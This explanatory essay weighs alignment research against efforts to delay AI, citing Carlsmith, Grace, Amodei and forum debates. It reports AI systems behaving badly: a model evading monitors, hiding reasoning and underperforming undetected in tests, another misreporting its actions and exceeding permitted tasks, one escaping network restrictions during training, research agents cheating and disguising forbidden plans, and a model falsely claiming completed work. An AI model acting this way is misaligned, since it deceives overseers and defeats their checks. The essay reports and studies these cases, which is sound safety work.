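# Alignment research or slowing competitors: how to divide effort between technical AI safety and delay

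## The choice between making AI safer and making it slower

People who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control have two broad ways to lower the risk. They can do technical work to make AI systems do what their developers and users want, or they can try to delay the most powerful systems so that the technical work has more time to succeed. Both approaches need money and skilled people, which are scarce.

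Technical safety research and delay depend on each other. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for delay because people need enough time at each stage to do the technical work of making sure that the next generation of systems will not destroy humanity. He expects AI systems to take over much of the safety research, but thinks the time available will still matter. By this reasoning, a year of delay is worth little if nobody does safety research during it.

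### The basic terms

Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including ways of checking that they do. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes safety tests on OpenAI's model Astra. The researchers found that Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. This makes checking difficult, because good behaviour in a test that a model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Building tests that models cannot distinguish from ordinary use is one kind of alignment research.

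Capability research makes AI systems more powerful, for example by finding a training method that produces an equally good model with a fraction of the computing power. It overlaps with safety research, since a technique that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a more useful product.

An AI takeover is an irreversible loss of human control to AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave an example of how one might begin. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could seize the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's judgement, and nobody has measured the risk. The episode would be a very expensive accident if engineers could clean the machines within weeks, but a takeover if they never could and the agents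 used the machines to stop people from shutting them down.

A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match its present capability. The top American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Amodei, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

The alignment tax is the extra time or money, or the lost performance, that comes from building an AI system safely rather than carelessly. According to Lotz, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. A rival that skips the wait saves two weeks per model. A company with a lead of a few months can stay ahead despite a two-week delay, but would fall behind if the delay were two years.

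### Four things that people call slowing down

The usual proposals would slow the growth of AI capability without switching off the systems that people already use. As Rodriguez points out, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and ChatGPT would work as before. The proposals differ a good deal in who would do the slowing and who would be slowed.

A developer can restrain itself without anyone else's consent. In 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the finished model against theft and to improve its alignment. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer slows down but stays in front, from "dropping out of the race", where it accepts that others will pass it. A developer that burns its lead can delay only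 for as long as the lead lasts. If it drops out, others continue the dangerous work, though it can still publish safety research that they may use.

Developers can also hold back together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body that would test the most advanced models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard. This would remove the fear that a rival will use the pause to get ahead, provided each company believes the others are complying. To provide that assurance, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside every company, with access much like an employee's. He concedes that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support.

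Governments can impose limits without developers' agreement. Rodriguez describes two designs. Under a system of checkpoints, a company builds freely until a model shows some dangerous capability, and must then prove that it can control the model before going further. This causes almost no delay if safety is easy to prove, but it relies on the kind of tests that Astra could recognise, and it takes effect when the dangerous model already exists. A speed limit would instead cap the computing power that a company may use to train one model, and raise the cap slowly. Better methods would make the cap less effective, since engineers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Some legislators want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams,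 2026). Any such law binds only the developers within a government's reach, which is why Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation and treats the international case as the hard one.

Another approach is denial, in which one side withholds chips, models or secrets to slow only the other. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei favours restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wants stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. An earlier example of secrecy is the physicist Leó Szilárd's work with colleagues to have journals hold back nuclear research that might have helped Germany.

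The people who argue for denial mostly argue about who should be in front. Export controls keep democratic nations at the forefront of AI, Amodei wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost. Anthropic (2026) hopes that such controls, with curbs on distillation, will give democracies a commanding lead by 2028 and spare them a neck-and-neck race with China. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial stake in this too.)

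Mixing up the four kinds causes confusion because an objection to one may not apply to another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this looks like an objection to a pause by America or by Anthropic while China carries on. That objection leaves open whether Amodei would want a pause that included every relevant party. He might still oppose one, since he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely, but those arguments need a separate defence.

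### What a delay does to the time for safety work

Suppose two developers are working toward the first AI system that could carry out a takeover if its alignment failed. At their current pace, the leader will be able to build it in month 24 and the rival in month 30. Safety researchers have until someone builds it. These figures are invented.

Suppose one measure slows both developers by twelve months and another, perhaps a chip embargo, slows only the rival by twelve months. The leader may build the system as soon as it can, wait for half its lead, or wait until the rival is about to catch up. The table gives the month in which the first dangerous system appears in each case.

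| | Leader builds at once | Leader spends half its lead | Leader spends its whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slowed | 24 | 27 | 30 |
| Both slowed by 12 months | 36 | 39 | 42 |
| Only the rival slowed by 12 months | 24 | 33 | 42 |

Slowing both the leader and the rival adds twelve months of calendar time, however the leader behaves. An embargo that slows only the rival stretches the lead from six months to eighteen. This adds no safety time if the leader goes straight ahead, six months if it spends half its lead on safety, and twelve if it spends all of it.

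Let T be the month in which the leader could build the system, L its lead, and w the longest it is willing to wait. The system then appears at T + min(w, L). Delaying everyone by d moves that to T + d + min(w, L), while delaying only the rival by d moves it to T + min(w, L + d). So if the leader would never wait more than four months and already has a six-month lead, lengthening the lead adds no time for safety work. The leader's waiting also can't delay the system by more than L. If the leader waits a full year with a six-month lead, the rival builds the system in month 30, and the leader's second six months of waiting affect only who builds it.

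In real races, rivals learn from the leader's published methods and its models' outputs, so a leader that slows down may slow them too. The example leaves this out by treating the rival's speed as independent of the leader's. Rodriguez describes an opposite effect, in which a company that pauses for a month could fall several months behind once AI systems do all the work of AI research, because its competitor's automated researchers would keep working and improving. A lead that looks like six months at today's pace would then run out sooner.

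Apart from any extra time it provides, a longer lead may be valuable because it makes the more careful developer more likely to finish first. How much this matters depends on whether that developer's extra care would be enough to prevent a takeover.

### How delay became a serious option

Differential technological development is the idea that people should speed up some technologies and hold back others. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom started from the premise that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development, at least while the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with a weapon that copies itself in the wild, a single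 breach could be fatal to humanity. He thought people can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and possibly in what order, so they should speed up protective ones, such as vaccines and sensors, and slow down dangerous ones, such as biological weapons.

Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to promote. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help with the other risks.

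In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he recast the premise as the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture sets no date, so it is compatible with a delay of decades and with alignment methods being developed before the systems that need them.

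Applied to AI, the principle recommends more alignment research and slower growth in capabilities. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published in December 2022, Katja Grace wrote that people worried about AI had pursued the first energetically and the second hardly at all. Many tried not to speed up capabilities but dismissed the idea of actively slowing them, and she collected a long list of their reasons. One was that restraint would fall mainly on the United States and the most careful companies, leaving the future to the reckless. Another was that worldwide agreement was out of reach. A third was that the gain would be trivial. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, held that if the careful laboratories backed off, Facebook's would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

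Grace mainly objected to a double standard. People who thought it absurdly ambitious to coordinate governments and companies had spent years trying to design a machine that could safely take over the world before anyone built an unsafe one. They made enormous efforts to overcome enormous difficulties in alignment but dismissed slowing AI down at the first difficulty. Grace argued that nobody had shown delay to be much harder than alignment, though she did not claim it was easy.

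Part of her evidence was a list of valuable technologies that have advanced far more slowly than they could have because of safety or ethical worries, including nuclear energy, human cloning and vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the disease killed 500,000 people a year. This is decent evidence against the claim that economic value makes a technology unstoppable. It carries less weight for a technology that states expect to decide their military standing. The obvious precedent there is nuclear weapons, and it is mixed, because states built them but then did a fair amount to limit their spread.

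Grace also doubted that AI development has the incentives of an arms race. In her version of the classic race, a side loses one unit by building weapons, and the side with more weapons takes ten units from the other, so each side does best to build whether or not the other does. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that building by either side destroys both, with each losing ten units, the best move is to copy the rival. Against a rival that builds, building loses six units on average, while holding back loses ten. Against a rival that holds back, building loses one unit on average, while holding back loses nothing.

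In one of Grace's spreadsheet models of how a developer should divide its effort, unaligned AI had only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of permanently locking in mediocre values. The rival put everything into capability, and if the developer put everything into safety, its own chance of finishing first fell from 50 per cent to zero. The developer still did best to put everything into safety, even though these assumptions seem to favour racing, because half of its safety work carried over to the rival. Grace did not consider the model very accurate. The result also depends heavily on the one-half figure, which is a guess, since a rival that ignored the research would gain nothing from it. She concluded that intuition is a poor guide to when racing is worthwhile.

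A defender of the old focus on technical research could answer that a failed alignment project mostly wastes its researchers' time, whereas a failed campaign for delay may do harm. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace replied that many of those researchers shared the worry. In a survey of the field, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. Byrnes's concern does seem a reason to choose campaign methods carefully, but it is hardly a reason to avoid examining delay, which was most of what Grace asked for. She also tentatively supported delay itself. Another post of 2022 went further and urged more people to work on "buying time" instead of technical research.

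By September 2026 the heads of leading laboratories were asking for a slower pace. Amodei made the case, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. Researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. Current models act as agents and sometimes really misbehave, so researchers can study the failures directly. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

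Grace gave reasons to want a delay even when there is little to study. In an extra year, relations between states can shift and public opinion can change, and either might make further delay possible.

### Who is choosing

Arguments on this subject tend to rely on the word "we", and Grace objected that speakers rarely specify whom they mean. "We" could be the United States, the AI safety community, or the speaker and a few friends, and each has different options.

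A society, or an imagined planner acting for it, decides how much total effort to put into alignment research, how much delay to seek, and which of the four routes to use. Because it can make these decisions together, it can fund the research that a delay is meant to allow time for. Carlsmith wants significant effort to go into restraint, but rejects the view that the safety community should nearly abandon technical work to promote restraint.

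An organisation controls only its own budget and has to take most of what others do as given. A charitable foundation must decide where its next grant will do the most good, which depends on what other funders already support. A laboratory must also choose how fast to move, and Amodei admits that this choice involves a tension. A company at the front can do more to move its competitors towards safer practices, but being at the front also speeds up the field.

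One person can rarely divide a career between alignment research and delay. Even if a society should put, say, four-fifths of its effort into alignment research, the next recruit might do more good working on delay when too few people are doing so. But a gifted mathematician with no feel for politics might still do more good in alignment research.

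## Comparing a researcher's work with time gained for everyone

An alignment researcher who leaves to work on delay takes one person's research away from the field, but if the delay happens, everyone still in the field has more time to finish. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez made this case in a November 2022 forum post, *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. They argued that a year's delay gives every alignment researcher another year, including the best ones, who they thought might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median researcher.

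They estimated that roughly 80 per cent of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment, and wanted about 50 per cent to do so while the other half bought time. The 80 per cent figure is loose because they defined buying time broadly, including tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models and papers that demonstrate how training can go wrong. One commenter thought that close to half the field was already buying time by that definition.

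### The break-even delay

How much delay would make up for one lost researcher? A rough formula gives the order of magnitude, though it is only an illustration and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose N researchers have T years before someone builds a dangerous system, and together they produce this much useful research:

W = N^k × T

The exponent k sets how much output grows as researchers are added. If k is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output. If k is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many researchers, because newcomers duplicate each other's work, take the less promising problems or need supervision.

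One researcher more or less changes W by a fraction of about k/N. An extra t years changes it by t/T. The two are equal when

t = kT/N

With 2,000 researchers, three years and k = 0.5, the break-even delay is 0.00075 years, or about 6.6 hours. A researcher of average ability who spent all three years trying to delay the dangerous system, and delayed it by seven hours, would contribute slightly more to alignment research than by doing the research directly. The table gives the break-even delay for fields of other sizes, again with three years to go.

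| Alignment researchers | Break-even delay if k = 0.5 | Break-even delay if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 44 hours | 88 hours |
| 600 | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 1,200 | 11 hours | 22 hours |
| 2,000 | 6.6 hours | 13 hours |

The threshold falls as the field grows, since more people can use each extra hour. It rises with the value of the departing person's research. In a field of 2,000, someone whose research is worth a fifth of the average needs to gain everyone 1.3 hours, while someone whose research is worth ten times the average needs to gain them 66. This is why Larsen and colleagues wanted the most promising researchers to stay where they were.

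Making every researcher more productive can have the same effect as delay. A forum user called Emrik pointed out in the comments that total work is the number of workers multiplied by their rate of work and the time they have, so raising any of the three by the same proportion adds the same amount of work. Software that made all 2,000 researchers 1 per cent more productive would be worth about 11 days of delay, and its developer would achieve as much as 40 time-buyers who each just broke even.

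### How many people should switch

That the first person should switch doesn't settle how many should follow. Each departure leaves fewer researchers to use the time gained. Suppose B people buy time, R people do research, and the time-buyers together gain D years, each contributing equally. The best split is the one at which moving one more person would gain as much through time as it loses through research:

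(D/B) ÷ (T + D) = k/R

With k = 0.5, an equal split is best only if the time-buyers together double the time left, from three years to six. The 80/20 split that Larsen and colleagues wanted to change would be best if the time-buyers together gained about five months. With k = 1, no finite delay would justify moving half the field to buying time.

Larsen and colleagues did expect buying time to have a very large effect. In a footnote to their post, they estimate that each hour a researcher spends on it yields 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of alignment research. In a field of about 300 people, and counting all research hours as equal, that means delaying AI by 18 to 60 seconds for every hour worked. At that rate, 150 people working for three years would delay AI by 2.25 to 7.5 years.

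So the 50 per cent recommendation roughly follows from the footnote, if the 150th time-buyer is as effective as the first. The weak point is the rate itself, because Larsen and colleagues offered no measured case of anyone delaying AI at that rate, though they described several of their assumptions as conservative and said they were revising the estimate. They also had other reasons for the shift, such as better relations with the AI companies and a belief that time gained late is worth more than time gained early because there are better models to study.

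### Thirty thousand people on the other side

The best-known objection came within hours from a forum user called Linch, who estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 30,000 people advancing AI capabilities. By this reasoning, buying time should be on average 100 times less efficient than safety research, so switching would make sense only for someone 100 times better at buying time.

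Emrik thought this was confused. The people pushing capabilities make success less likely whichever job one takes, so their number cancels out. If 300 people do alignment research, an average one contributes about 0.3 per cent of it, and a time-buyer breaks even by saving 0.3 per cent of the time. (This is the formula above with k equal to 1.)

Linch replied that delay conflicts with the interests of those 30,000 people in a way that safety research doesn't. If a safety method were as easy to install as a free software package, all the major laboratories would probably use it and might even be grateful for it. But asking them to hold off building their product gets harder as more people have a stake in the decision.

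The two calculations are compatible. Suppose M people do capability research, and their speed rises with M^k, just as alignment output rises with N^k. Losing one of them then stretches the remaining time by a fraction k/M. A time-buyer has to stretch it by k/N to break even, and so must offset the work of

(k/N) ÷ (k/M) = M/N

capability workers. With 30,000 on one side and 300 on the other, that is 100 people, which is Linch's number. And 100 people out of 30,000 is a third of one per cent, which is Emrik's. Emrik worked out how much time the person must gain, and Linch how hard it would be to gain it by ordinary means. Someone who tried to do it by talking capability researchers into resigning would need a resignation every eleven days for three years, and their employers would have to leave the jobs empty.

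The ratio assumes that k is the same on both sides. If capability research makes better use of extra people than alignment research, each departure slows it more, and the time-buyer needs fewer than 100 departures. If the supply of chips is the real limit on capability research, each departure slows it less, and the time-buyer needs more than 100.

### The two sides today

Linch was guessing at both numbers. Better counts now exist, although on the capability side they measure very different groups of people.

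Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical safety work at about 600 full-time equivalents, twice his figure for 2022, and non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, at nearly 500. These are educated guesses based on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published research. One reader noticed that he had raised his totals for earlier years and suspected an undercount of 50 to 100 per cent, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff. McAleese replied that the revisions came partly from a simpler method and a longer list of organisations.

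His figures also suggest that the field has moved somewhat in the direction Larsen and colleagues wanted. Non-technical staff were about a quarter of the total in 2022 and about 45 per cent in 2025. But many non-technical staff work on things other than delay, and some technical staff build the tests that Larsen and colleagues counted as buying time.

Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and websites and found 373 people working full time on safety at the frontier companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai defined safety broadly, including ordinary security and the effects of chatbots on users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the safety count was too low but declined to give their own. The 11,000 overstates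 the number of capability researchers because it includes all other staff. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and related jobs made up 31 per cent of Anthropic's openings and 28 per cent of OpenAI's.

A wider measure is the number of authors at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* gives 25,677 for 2025. An even wider measure includes everyone in the United States who designs, trains, adapts or deploys AI systems. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that number at about 519,000.

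| Who counts as a capability worker | Number | Number for each of 600 technical safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| All staff at four leading companies | 11,000 | 18 |
| Authors at NeurIPS 2025 | 25,677 | 43 |
| AI development workers in the United States | 519,000 | 865 |

The last row is surely the wrong one to use here, because an engineer who adapts an existing model for an insurance company does little to bring forward the first system capable of a takeover. The people who determine when that system arrives mostly work at the leading companies or write the papers those companies use. So a time-buyer today may need to offset something like 20 to 40 capability workers. That is fewer than Linch's 100, but still far more than one person could offset by argument alone.

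There is also little sign that the ratio is improving. NeurIPS had 9,617 authors in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* (2026), so their number has grown 2.7-fold, while McAleese's count of technical safety staff doubled. The conference's popularity may explain part of the growth in authors.

### What could slow that many people

Slowing all 30,000 people by a third of one per cent offsets the work of 100 of them. A decision that binds a whole company or industry can slow people by that much, and a few people can sometimes bring about such a decision.

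Larsen and colleagues singled out three kinds of work: model evaluations, papers that ground theoretical safety arguments in experiments, and outreach to AI companies and other machine-learning researchers. In an evaluation, a small team designs a test for dangerous behaviour, a company runs it on a model it is about to release, and a bad result leads that company to stop and warn the others. They hoped that a compelling result could make several companies slow down and might add years. In a field of 600 with k = 0.5, ten people who spent three years on such a test would meet the threshold if it delayed the dangerous system by only about nine days.

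They also favoured restraint in publishing. One published trick for running parts of a neural network in parallel made Google's language model PaLM about 15 per cent faster. If its discoverers had kept it to themselves, everyone else would have gone without it until somebody rediscovered it. A few people can make this choice, and it affects every competitor who would have read the paper.

Papers and outreach take more steps to gain time. A paper may show that an AI agent can seem to learn one goal while really learning another, but this gains time only if people with authority over training or release are persuaded and actually slow down. The follow-up post *Ways to buy time* begins its list with new materials on the arguments for AI risk, which depend on the same steps. In the comments on the original post, a forum user called Max Clarke suggested that the audience might be small enough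 to influence. Perhaps only 30 people were really advancing alignment and 3,000 advancing capabilities, so the other 270 alignment researchers might influence those 3,000, about eleven each, though Clarke thought this a very big "if".

Government can bind the most people at once, but Larsen and colleagues admitted they had little experience with government. One commenter worried that researchers were dismissing government action as hopeless without learning how governments work. The commenter also named competition law as an obstacle to agreements between companies.

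Anthropic's delay in 2026 lasted at least six weeks. If k is 0.5, delaying the first dangerous system by six weeks would be worth as much as three years of work by about 46 researchers in a field of 600. But a six-week delay at one company doesn't delay the first dangerous system by six weeks when a rival is close behind.

A successful campaign can still fall short of the threshold if many people worked on it. Suppose 1,000 people work for three years and win a six-month delay. That is an average of 4.4 hours of delay per person, which is below the threshold even for a field of 2,000. But the comparison only applies to people who would otherwise have done alignment research. The field loses no research when a campaign hires a lobbyist who would otherwise have worked for a bank.

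### Serial work, growth and AI researchers

The formula treats people and years as interchangeable, but adding people doesn't speed up some research. Nate Soares gave an example in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Suppose that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If advanced AI is 26 years away, then bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so gets all 900 parallel person-years done.

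Once somebody is working on each of the four long pieces, another researcher adds nothing to them, so k is effectively zero and any useful delay is worth more than another recruit. But most delays in the example aren't useful. If AI is 20 years away, the work needs five more years to finish, so a delay of four years achieves nothing. A delay of a few hours is valuable only because nobody knows when AI will arrive or when the work will be done, which leaves a very small chance that those hours let the work finish in time.

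How much of alignment is like this is a matter of judgement. Soares thinks that finding the right concepts is mostly serial work, whereas many people can study the behaviour of existing models at the same time. A commenter on his post doubted that the effect on the arrival date matters most. The commenter cared more about the time between understanding the basic shape of such systems and having strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future. On that view, a delay outside that period gains little.

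Growth in the field favours delay, because extra time comes at the end, when there are more people to use it. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21 per cent a year to technical safety staff. If that continues for three years, the break-even delay for a field that starts at 600 drops from 22 hours to about 14. Emrik raised a consideration on the other side, which is that research also compounds. A good idea published now makes later researchers more productive, and the more of them there are, the more it is worth. (Emrik first called the multiplier argument perhaps the most important thing ever posted on the forum, and later became much less optimistic about buying time.)

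AI systems that do research affect both sides of the comparison. Suppose they come to do the alignment work of 18,000 people, alongside 2,000 humans. One human's share of the total falls tenfold, and so does the break-even delay, to about 40 minutes. This strongly favors switching to delay, unless AI systems also do most of the capability research. In that case, an engineer's resignation hardly slows the research, and persuading engineers to resign becomes nearly useless for gaining even 40 minutes. Someone seeking delay would have to influence how much computing power companies have and what they use it for.

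Finally, the delay can be negative. The forum user habryka, in a comment on the post by Larsen and colleagues, expected many of these efforts to bring advanced AI closer, because people who hear how powerful it will be tend to want a part in building it. The thresholds are so low that even a small chance of this matters a great deal. A time-buyer with a 55 per cent chance of delaying AI by three days and a 45 per cent chance of hastening it by three days has an expected gain of 7.2 hours, just above the threshold for a field of 2,000. At 54 per cent the gain is 5.8 hours, below the threshold, and the person should have stayed in research, but nobody can estimate the effect of their own campaigning to within one percentage point.

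Alignment research can also speed up AI when its results help to build more powerful systems. By the same arithmetic, if an average researcher in that field of 2,000 publishes a method that makes the dangerous system arrive seven hours sooner, this cancels out three years of their work.

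## Estimating what more alignment research buys

For alignment research to prevent an AI takeover, researchers must find a method that works on the models they can test. The method must then keep working on models strong enough to take over, and the companies building those models must use it despite the alignment tax. If the research also speeds up AI development, the speedup cancels some of the gain.

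A rough formula combines these steps. Let f be the chance that researchers find a method, s the chance that it carries over to much stronger models, and a the chance that every developer who matters adopts it, each assuming that the earlier steps went well. Let R be the risk of takeover without the research, m the number of months by which the research brings dangerous models forward, and h the risk that each lost month adds. Then

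fall in risk = R × f × s × a − h × m

Suppose R is 20 per cent, the research takes three months, and each of those months adds half a percentage point of risk. The table shows the result for different values of the other three variables. All the figures are invented.

| | f | s | a | Fall in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weak step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.7 |
| Researchers rarely find a method | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
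| Methods rarely carry over to stronger models | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Developers often decline to use them | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

When methods rarely carry over, the research slightly increases the risk, even though researchers find methods just as often as when there is no weak step. If they found a method every time, the risk would still fall by only 0.1 points. Raising s from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the risk by 1.1 points.

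Getting enough developers to adopt an alignment method is harder than it looks, because a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe. If four companies could each build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of using the method, the chance that all four use it is about 66 per cent.

### Automated researchers

Most of the encouraging evidence from 2026 is about f, and much of it comes from AI agents that do alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that, with very little human help, retrains models to reduce safety failures. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

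In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
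| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, asserts something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of success without doing what the user wants |
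| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours trying to fix the failure in a small open-weight model. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the outcome, and the agents read one another's results before trying again. The agents were not allowed to train on benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour, and another AI system read their code to enforce this.

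A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A model that went from 60 to 90 per cent had closed 75 per cent of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method that did not improve every one of them scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

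According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the methods also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method outperformed the human proposals on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20 per cent of the gap, compared with 85 per cent for the agents.

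Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the humans submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and luck usually inflates the best of many noisy scores. Still, the price difference is large. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five of them running for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips for training. One researcher at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

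The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but a few times they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that later ones might.

One experiment came closer to the situation that matters most, in which a weaker AI system has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 after the full training. This is impressive, but Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the scores, and the audit covered only the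 ten failures. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks.

### Whether the methods carry over to stronger models

Most of the experiments used models with two to seven billion parameters, so a model a few times larger is still far behind the frontier. The record at the frontier was mixed in 2026.

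According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But it was harder to monitor. Developers check a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

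Astra did these things largely because testers told it to, so the results can't show much about how often it would do them unprompted. But they weaken the evidence that it behaves well, because developers can learn less from an innocent-looking chain of thought if the model can produce one while misbehaving.

OpenAI shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for. Whatever had improved Astra's alignment was evidently not enough for this version.

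The tests caught the problem and the company acted on the results, which is a fair point in favor of alignment research. That protects customers, but an unreleased model can also cause trouble during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a different OpenAI model got around its network restrictions during a training run on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

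The automated researchers' successes and OpenAI's setbacks are both weak evidence about superhuman systems. In both cases, people could still recognise the misbehaviour they were looking for, at least when they had set up the test themselves. They may not be able to do this with a system that outperforms them at nearly everything.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could mislead people even if the agents doing it are not trying to sabotage it. Some research tasks, such as writing code that runs, have a clear test of success, but others depend on judgements that people systematically get wrong, such as how much an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Current models already make cruder errors. When GPT-5.5's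 developers gave it an impossible coding task, it falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of cases.

They also expect errors in how results are combined. Suppose a safety team starts with even odds that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, then reads ten papers that each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about one in a thousand. If all ten rest on the same untested assumption and so amount to a single paper, it falls only to one in three. AI agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences somebody eventually notices such a mistake, but here it could lead a company to deploy the model before anyone does.

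Chen and colleagues cite this argument, and they chose their ten failures because public tests for them exist. The two groups therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Automated research seems to be raising f quickly for failures that people can measure, but it has hardly changed s for failures that they can't.

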